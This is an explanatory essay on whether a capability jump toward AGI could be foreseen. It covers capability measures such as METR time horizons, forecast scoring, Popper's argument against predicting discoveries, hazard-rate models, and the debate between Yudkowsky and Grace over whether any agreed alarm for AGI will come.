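# Could a jump toward AGI be detected in advance? The difficulty of forecasting scientific breakthroughs

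## What it means to see a breakthrough coming

A breakthrough is a discovery or invention that makes possible what experts had thought distant or impossible. Historians can usually trace the steps that led to one, but people at the time often could not see where those steps were leading. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters disagree about whether they could have done better. Much of the current argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, which several companies are trying to build. It means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. If AGI arrives after years of recognisable signs, governments and developers will have time to write rules and try out safeguards, but if it arrives suddenly, they will have to rely on what they have already prepared.

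A sudden arrival of AGI would involve a capability jump, a gain in what AI can do that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same period. Lead time is the time between a recognisable sign of an event and the event itself, and it can depend on where the observer is. An undersea earthquake may give a town across the ocean many hours of lead time before the tsunami, but a town on the near shore ten minutes. Similarly, a researcher inside the company that builds AGI might have months of notice that a newspaper reader does not.

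### What counts as AGI

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term AGI in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Definitions have multiplied since. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do more or less any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not very general, and that an unmeasurable definition hardly counts as one. The objection about measurement matters most for forecasting, because two people who expect AGI in 2030 and 2045 may disagree only about what counts as AGI.

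*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to set a threshold for AGI by drawing on the tests psychologists give to people. It splits cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and sets 100% at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That is a lower bar than skilled human performance across nearly all intellectual work, since a well-educated adult does not have the skills of both a surgeon and a tax lawyer. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided. On that view, AGI has no natural arrival date, so anyone who forecasts one has to choose a cut-off.

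### Measures of AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions from early 2025, the best model at first scored 13.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. Once models approach 100%, a benchmark saturates, meaning it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. A capabilities index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, partly solves this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, so that models from different years appear on the same scale.

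Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average error from its size, data and training compute. One common form is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from small, cheap models, then use the formula to predict the error of a large, expensive one.

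Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

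P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which P equals one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

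These figures show what a jump would have looked like in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 56 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the trend pointed to a little over an hour and a half by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a much faster year, which might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. That would have been about 22 months of ordinary progress in less than six months. GPT-5, released in August, represented about nine months of ordinary progress. Greenblatt concluded that AI was improving perhaps 50% faster than it had historically, without any very large jump.

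Whether a gain counts as a jump also depends on how progress is measured and which earlier trend it is compared with. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is nearly twice the pace of the seven-month trend but only somewhat faster than the 131-day doubling that METR had already measured for models since 2023.

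### Forecasting, noticing and agreeing

Detecting AGI in advance could mean forecasting the date it arrives, noticing a jump while it is happening, or agreeing beforehand on a sign to act on. Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others.

Forecasters usually give a range of dates and sum it up with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes its forecasters' medians and revises them. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that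 a harder milestone, AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, would probably come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A probability forecast is never simply right or wrong unless it is 0% or 100%, so forecasters score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always gets 0.25.

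Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives numbers to try this on. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. That amounts to an 80% chance of passing 15 hours and a 20% chance of passing 40. Suppose the year ends at 27 hours, the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The statement about 15 hours then scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the statement about 40 hours scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, both very good. Had the horizon passed 40 hours, the second would have scored 0.64. (The test is rough, because the 27 hours come from newer and harder tasks. Cotra had decided by March that the January forecast was much too low.)

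Because the score squares each error, forecasters can expect the best average score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by stating 80%, and a worse score of 0.20 by stating 100%. But the score means little without many forecasts. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened gets a poor score of 0.81, though they may still have reasoned well. AGI will arrive at most once, so trust in a forecast of it has to rest on the forecaster's record on smaller questions.

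Researchers can notice a jump without predicting it if their measurements are quick and precise enough. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could have been almost nothing or more than two years of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Cotra attributed the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks in the test. Other evidence, such as AI agents writing a working web browser, suggested a real gain, but the horizon estimate alone could not establish its size.

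An agreed sign is valuable because of what people do when they see it. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, as Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) points out, but people leave the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. AI companies have written down a few signs of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Informed people could therefore disagree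 for some days about whether even a written condition had been met, and one company's rule is still far from an alarm that everyone hears.

### Known goals and unknown ideas

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experiments at the European laboratory CERN found it in 2012. Researchers knew what they were looking for and roughly how to find it, by building a powerful enough collider and sifting through the collisions. Henri Becquerel, by contrast, discovered radioactivity by accident in 1896. He was studying whether sunlight made uranium salts give off X-rays, and found that salts left in a dark drawer had marked a photographic plate anyway. Nobody in 1890 could have estimated the probability that radioactivity would be discovered by 1900, because nobody yet had the concept.

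A stated conjecture in mathematics falls in between. Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, and until its proof, with AI, in November 2026, mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove but not how. A forecaster could at least ask when a proof would come, but could not tell from the goal alone how far away it was, since the proof might need one more idea or ten.

People can describe the goal of AGI in advance, though less precisely than they can state a conjecture. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues chose specify what an AI would have to do, but not how to build it. People disagree about what building it will take. If more computing power, more data and steady engineering are enough, AGI resembles the Higgs boson, and spending and trends should give a fair idea of how close it is. If it also needs an idea that nobody has yet, AGI is closer to an unproved conjecture,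 and forecasters may learn little about the missing idea from progress on everything else. The scores from 2023 and 2025 fit either view, because the total doubled while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. One reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay adds that the abilities which reach human level first will keep improving while developers work on the last one. By the time the last one reaches human level, the others may be well beyond it, so the first AGI could look like a leap even if every part of it improved gradually.

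Another reader of the essay used a die to show how a forecast can be well calibrated and still give no warning. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period if it has not happened yet, is 1 in 20 at every roll. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 appears. A discovery that depends on a single lucky insight might behave like this. A discovery that depends on accumulating parts would have a rising hazard rate, and a forecaster who tracked the parts could see it rise.

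### The main positions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because to predict an idea in full would be to have it already. Yudkowsky thinks signs of AGI may well appear, but that people will be able to dispute them until very near the end, so there will never be an agreed alarm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects weaker systems to change the world visibly before stronger ones arrive, which would give people a trend to follow. A more recent criticism is that the trends themselves are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons projected from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own research work.

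These positions part on several questions, most of them open to evidence:

- Did the experts closest to famous discoveries see them coming?
- How accurate have forecasts of technology and AI been when someone kept score?
- Can developers predict a large model's abilities from smaller models, or do some abilities appear abruptly?
- Would existing tests show a capability jump while it was happening?
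- Did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis come with any warning?
- Could a small group build AGI in secret?
- How much do AI companies know about their unreleased models before the public does?

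## The argument that discoveries cannot be predicted at all

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for the view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, was arguing about history rather than technology. He opposed the belief that history follows laws, which he called historicism and which Marxists held when they predicted the end of capitalism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), as the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he admitted that the book showed only that historicism was a poor method, but he announced that he had since refuted it on strictly logical grounds. The refutation depends on a claim about scientific discovery. If that claim holds without exception, nobody can forecast AGI or any other breakthrough.

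### Popper's five steps

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that works the way theoretical physics does.
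5. So historicism has the wrong aim, and collapses.

The argument depends most on its claim about scientific knowledge. Popper reasoned that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it worked, the internet would have been part of what people knew in 1957 and no longer a future discovery. Popper found this convincing in itself but admitted that it was not a logical proof.

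McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the food supply and population growth of his day. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food. A forecast can also be new knowledge that changes the outcome. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy them and change their practices.

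Popper accepted that some things can be predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") and prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so they know the conditions will hold. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They state one condition, but their forecast also depends on others that nobody could list in full.

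Popper also warned against treating trends as laws. He agreed that watching trends could be useful, but he thought a trend could not support an unconditional forecast because it can stop when the conditions that produced it change. Another difficulty is that human history happens only once. In a passage that the website Farnam Street reproduces, Popper says that studying one caterpillar, however closely, would not help anyone foresee the butterfly. Biologists can predict the butterfly because they have seen other caterpillars change. Nobody has seen another civilisation build AGI, so a forecaster has to decide which earlier discoveries are similar enough to learn from.

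### Predicting one's own results

Popper offered the missing proof in *The Open Universe*, which he had mostly written by 1962 but published only in 1982. He claimed that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He inferred from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

Popper also argued against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intelligence that knew every law of physics and the state of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Popper asked what would happen if that intelligence were part of the world it was predicting. Takács gives an example, adapted from Donald MacKay, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Suppose that Peter's brain is as mechanical as a computer, and that he can read its complete state S on a monitor and knows the laws L that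 govern it. From L and S, Peter correctly calculates that he will do P. But reading the result changes his brain's state to S′, which is S plus the knowledge of P, and the same laws may lead from S′ to a different action, P′. If Peter recalculates and reads the new result, his brain changes again.

A prediction caught in this loop can still come true. If Peter predicts that he will order paella, reads the prediction and still wants paella, he was right. Failure is guaranteed only if something works against the prediction. Takács borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which an all-knowing computer must announce by 11:59 whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. A simple circuit detects the announcement and lights the other bulb, so whichever bulb the computer announces will be wrong, despite everything it knows about the circuit.

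Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Rummens and Cuypers, whose view Takács reports and rejects, think the problem comes from revealing the prediction, so a computer that kept its forecast secret could have been right. Victor Gijsbers thinks the problem can arise even with a secret forecast, because the circuit could do the opposite if it could run the computer's own calculation. He thinks the problem has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

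In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert proved a related limit mathematically. Even if the universe were deterministic, no method of prediction inside it could be correct every time. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limit holds even in a universe with a finite number of possible states and for machines more powerful than any ordinary computer.

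These are limits on predictors that must be right every time, or right against an opponent. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". A forecaster who gives a discovery a 70% chance by 2040 is not claiming certainty. Forecasters usually have no opponent either, because publishing a forecast doesn't change the physical facts behind a discovery. Researchers and governments do respond to forecasts, and a widely believed forecast of AGI might attract more money or lead a government to slow the work down. Forecasters of elections and bank runs have the same problem but still do better than guessing.

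### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's idea with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, so the invention can no longer be predicted. MacIntyre applied this argument to discoveries that consist mainly in forming a radically new concept, and he thought such discoveries could still be explained afterwards.

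Prediction and discovery do sometimes merge in this way, as when most of the work of discovering Neptune went into predicting its position. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet had to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper liked to cite the case as a severe test of Newton's theory.

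But the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction describes the invention by its purpose, without mentioning rims or axles. Most forecasts of AGI are like this. However, knowing an invention's purpose is little help in estimating how far off it is. People have wanted to cure the common cold for a very long time, for example, and still can't.

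### What the argument leaves open

*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, argues that Popper made his main claim true by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and nobody knows now. This definition implies that nobody has such knowledge today, but not that anyone ever will. The article compares Popper to a professor who announces that students will miss some exam questions because they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. Unforeseen discoveries will probably still shape history, according to the article, but the reason to think so is that they have done so before, which is evidence from experience, not logic.

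McDonough thinks the argument defeats theories like Marx's, which claim to be scientific, but fails against the intuitive historicism in Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse was less persuaded. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), a review of Popper's book, he often could not tell whose theory Popper was attacking, and he called the announced collapse of historicism premature.

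The Mises Wire critic mentions a simpler reply, that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. This objection seems more useful for forecasting. Popper and MacIntyre give good reason to think that nobody can know the content of a discovery before it is made, but planning for one usually requires knowing other things, such as whether it will happen, by when, and how often such discoveries occur.

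Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, a mathematician who could not write a line of the proof could still predict that somebody would settle the question one day. Confidently predicting a proof, rather than just an answer, also meant claiming that the theorem was true, which many mathematicians already believed. Popper's argument does not rule out adding a date and a probability to such a prediction, but it does not help to choose them.

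Rates can be easier to forecast than single events. Suppose a field has 100 open problems, each with an independent 5% chance of being solved in any year. The expected number of solutions next year is five, and there is about a 97% chance that the actual number will be between one and nine, even though nobody can say which problems will be solved or what ideas will solve them. Life insurers rely on the same effect when they set premiums without knowing who will die. The effect fails if the chances are not independent, for instance if one new method makes dozens of problems solvable at once.

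### A constant chance and a series of steps

The argument that discoveries come without warning also has a statistical version, which the objections to Popper do not refute. In this version, a forecaster may know the exact probability of a discovery and still have no lead time.

Suppose that a discovery depends on one insight, and that somebody has a 5% chance of having it in any year. The chance that nobody has had it after n years is 0.95ⁿ. The expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. The median wait is the n for which 0.95ⁿ = 0.5, which is about 13.5 years. It is shorter than the expected wait because a few very long waits pull up the average. If m years pass without the discovery, the chance of waiting at least n more is

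0.95ᵐ⁺ⁿ / 0.95ᵐ = 0.95ⁿ

Because m has dropped out, the years already spent waiting make no difference. Even on the day before the discovery, the expected wait is still 20 years and the median about 13.5. The hazard rate is constant, as it is with the twenty-sided die.

Now suppose the discovery needs five steps in a fixed order. Each has a 25% chance of completion in any year once the one before it is done, and researchers can finish at most one a year. Each step takes four years on average, so the total expected wait is again 20 years. But this time, an observer who can see when each step is completed can revise the expected wait to 16 years after the first step, then to 12, 8 and finally 4.

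| | One insight, 5% a year | Five steps, 25% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait at the start | 20 years | 20 years |
| Median wait at the start | about 13.5 years | between 18 and 19 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 23% | 0.1% |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 40% | 8% |
| Expected wait on the day before arrival | 20 years | 4 years |

Even when four steps of the five-step discovery are complete, its timing remains uncertain. The last step has a constant hazard rate of 25% a year, so it could come within months, and it has an even chance of coming within about two and a half years. For an observer who knows that there are five steps but cannot see them, the signal is much weaker, and the hazard rate rises to about 3% in the tenth year and 11% in the twentieth.

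Nassim Taleb retells the story of the wheel in *The Black Swan*, and Shortform, which publishes book summaries, connects it with the law of iterated expectations. Under this rule of probability, a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. That is a weaker claim than Shortform's version, which describes cases where predicting something means already knowing it. In the five-step case, a forecaster at the start expects to wait 20 years. A year later, there is a 25% chance that one step is complete and the remaining wait is 16 years, and a 75% chance that it is still 20. The average is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 20 = 19, which is the original 20 less the year that has passed. So forecasters should expect evidence to move their forecasts, but they cannot know in advance which way.

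In practice nobody knows the yearly chance, and this can make warning worse, because a careful forecaster can become steadily less worried right up to the discovery. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 2% a year. The forecast for the first year should then be 6%. If 20 years pass without the discovery, the forecaster should be about 85% confident in the lower rate, and the forecast for the next year drops to about 3%.

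The choice between the models depends mostly on whether anyone can list what remains to be done, check each item separately, and be fairly sure that the list is complete. Would-be aviators could name lift, power and control as separate problems, while the chemists who found nuclear fission were looking for something else. Past cases would also help if enough of them were comparable, since one discovery can hardly show which model is right. Among 100 discoveries of the one-insight kind, about 23 would arrive within five years of the start, and among 100 of the five-step kind, probably none would.

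Popper's argument still has force against a list of steps, because nobody can list a step that depends on a concept nobody has formed. Nobody can rule out a shortcut that depends on such a concept, either. If the five-step case also includes a 2% yearly chance that somebody finds a way around all the remaining steps, the shortcut comes first nearly a third of the time.

Progress toward AGI may combine the two models, with steps that an observer can mark as complete and perhaps a missing insight, for instance about long-term memory. Observers who agree on which steps are complete can still disagree about how many remain. If each remaining step takes four years on average, someone who thinks one is left expects AGI in four years, and someone who thinks three are left expects it in twelve.

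## The argument that no agreed warning of AGI will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects people to keep disagreeing about how many steps remain to AGI until it exists. In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, he answered people who thought AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful yet. He wrote that, in practice, they were waiting for an unspecified event after which everyone would know it was time to start.

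Yudkowsky makes two independent claims. The first is that almost nobody can tell how far away a major technology is if it is more than a year or two off. The second is that even when good evidence appears, people won't act on it together unless something makes it acceptable to react, and that no sign of AGI will do this.

### Why experts may not know how close AGI is

Yudkowsky begins by noting that even Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi misjudged how close they were to their own achievements. He thinks researchers say "fifty years away" when they can't see how to do something. They often still can't see how two years before it is done, so their estimates are a poor guide to when it will happen.

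When AGI arrives also depends on the most knowledgeable project, while most people who give opinions on the date have only average knowledge. To know that AGI is decades away, a researcher would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each will be to find. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will know this until almost all the pieces are in place. He therefore gave a substantial probability to outsiders seeing little until AGI exists, much as most of the world first heard of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

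One reader of the essay, who worked on applications of machine learning, replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. New papers from the top conferences surprised this reader about equally often by what AI could do and by what it still couldn't. If secret research were far ahead of published research, the reader would not expect such an even split, unless the secretive researchers were unusually strategic about what they published.

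The reply seems right, but the word "weak" matters. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a secret project is close to AGI. If there is such a project, they think there is a 60% chance that published research would look ordinary anyway, and if there isn't, a 95% chance. When published research does look ordinary, the chance of a secret project falls to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

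So the lack of visible signs removes about a third of the worry. It would remove more if secrets were harder to keep.

Yudkowsky also argues that researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard they find their present work are in effect assuming that they will keep using their present tools. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes for anything the whole research community can do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five, which matched his own impression, though he didn't know the respondents' credentials. On that estimate, a student in 2017 could fairly easily do most of what had been barely possible in 2012. Leading researchers' work will still feel hard as tools improve, because companies pay leading engineers to do what students can't yet do easily.

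He also doubted that confident long-range forecasts came from any worked-out model. At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", for example, "it" must mean the trophy. Programs were then scoring between 50% and 60%, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years.

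That forecast seems to have come true, but narrowly. A comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* reports that GPT-2 raised the best score from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for humans. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, about when the two years ran out, and another model had scored about 90% before the end of that year.

Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to name some lesser things that will be impossible in two. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a person can know too little about current research to make short-term predictions and still make meaningful long-term ones. This is true in some fields. Anyone in London can predict that July will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July. Such long-range forecasts depend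 on a stable regularity. The reader who worked on applications suggested one, that performance on benchmarks seemed to improve in proportion to computing power, but admitted that their own guesses at a date for AGI had contradicted each other.

An expert can also admit to not knowing. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls saying in a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but was radically uncertain how long it would take. Critics on Twitter later ridiculed him for it. But Yudkowsky guesses that the best forecasters of earlier inventions would have said "could be tomorrow, could be decades", both when the invention was decades away and when it was a day away. That answer may be as accurate as anyone can manage, but nobody could use it as a warning because it would be the same in both cases.

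### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky's claim about groups relies on an experiment by the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a room while white smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to show no concern.

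The experimenters also ran eight groups of three real participants. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of at least one report from a group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. One of the 24 students reported it within the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

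Yudkowsky attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look frightened of something that may be harmless, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, and everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that there is no danger. The students who stayed gave a different account. They said they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

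Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thinks many people who call the timing of AGI too uncertain to act on are really worried about looking foolish. As a test, he suggests that someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but hesitates to act, imagine that everyone else on Earth believes the same and thinks it right to act. If the hesitation disappears, uncertainty about the date was not what caused it.

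Yudkowsky expects nothing to create this common knowledge before AGI does. Leading researchers had written that, to be convinced AGI was near, they would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or meet an AI that seemed intelligent in ways they could not explain. He replied that only the people who build AGI will see how to build it, that the work will feel difficult throughout, and that an AI that impressive would already be AGI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, one reader wrote that it seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether this meant AGI had arrived. Most researchers thought it had not, so the matter was not settled even when an AI arguably met a condition that leading researchers had proposed.

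### What people do when a real alarm rings

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with his account of alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm also rang. The person alone jumped up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions and left quickly once somebody in a vest told them to go.

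Real fires provide some similar evidence. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Ed Galea, an expert on evacuation, said that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace is unsure how far this explains the deaths, since the alarm may have come too late.

She herself thinks alarms work in several ways at once. They wake people who are asleep, warn people in other parts of a building, and give a nervous person a reason to cite besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories they also carry authority, because somebody decided in advance that everyone must go outside. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay emphasised that people respond to alarms because they have practised since childhood, and so might also be trained to respond to some fairly arbitrary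 advance in AI.

This evidence is weak, because the researchers never wrote up the rerun and the footage shows only people sitting with actors, whose calm was the point of the test. It still shows that common knowledge of an alarm is not always enough to make people move. But Yudkowsky could accept this and still argue that AGI will lack even an imperfect alarm.

Grace's more important objection is that people often act on dangers without any alarm. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer, and in 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences strongly supported the theory that certain gases used in spray cans and refrigerators were causing it. Several countries then banned some uses of the gases, before scientists reported the most dramatic sign of damage, the hole over Antarctica, in 1985. Biologists also met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions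 for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although some scientists opposed the restrictions throughout.

In Grace's picture, one person casually mentions a worry, another admits to sharing it, and concern grows or fades as they compare impressions. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She also doubts that embarrassment about fear is the main cause of inaction. In an earlier experiment, Latané and Darley had students overhear what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room. Students who thought four others could also hear it were less likely to help, even though those others couldn't see what they did. Grace suspects that people are more generally reluctant to break from what a group is doing. If so, the first person to act makes it easier for the next.

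One reader of Grace's essay thought there was remarkably little evidence of people coordinating well ahead of a danger, and listed the response to Covid-19, the Chernobyl reactor accident and continuing global warming as failures. The ozone case shows early action is possible, but manufacturers could replace the gas in spray cans fairly cheaply. Companies and governments that expect large gains from AGI have much more to lose by slowing down.

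Grace recommends creating alarms deliberately, by choosing measurable signs of AI progress in advance and getting respected authorities to agree on what precautions each sign should trigger. Smoke detectors work similarly, because people install them and agree to leave when they ring before there is a fire. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is one company's attempt at such an alarm. In 2017, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would describe a convincing alarm, and expected that the next person to try would propose something completely different.

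### How chess and Go stopped counting as signs

Some people once thought that winning the world chess championship would require a computer scientist to make progress toward AGI. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. After looking at how Deep Blue worked, most observers decided that they had learned something about chess, which a machine could play superbly with methods that were of little use for anything else.

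Yudkowsky thinks sceptics, who are often accused of moving the goalposts in such cases, have a point, because of what he calls adverse selection. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a program can get around the need for it, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

Some people had named Go as a later and better sign, although one reader of the essay remembered only predictions that mastering Go would take another ten years or more. When DeepMind's AlphaGo began beating leading professionals in 2016, Yudkowsky thought its methods were much more general than Deep Blue's, and he changed his mind about how much existing techniques could achieve. But he did not know whether a win at Go usually comes ten years before AGI, because he would have needed to watch a thousand Earths develop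 AI and collect the statistics to find out.

A small calculation shows how a milestone can be real evidence and still settle nothing. Suppose two observers, Ann and Ben, both think there is a 10% chance that AGI is near. If AGI is near, the milestone has an even chance of falling in the next few years. If AGI is far off, the milestone can fall only if there is a shortcut, meaning a narrow method that avoids the need for general intelligence, and then it also has an even chance. Let s be the probability that a shortcut exists. Once the milestone falls, the even chances cancel out, and the probability that AGI is near becomes

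0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9s)

Ann thought a shortcut unlikely and put its probability, s, at 30%, while Ben put it at 90%. If three milestones are reached and each has an independent chance s of a shortcut, s³ replaces s in the formula.

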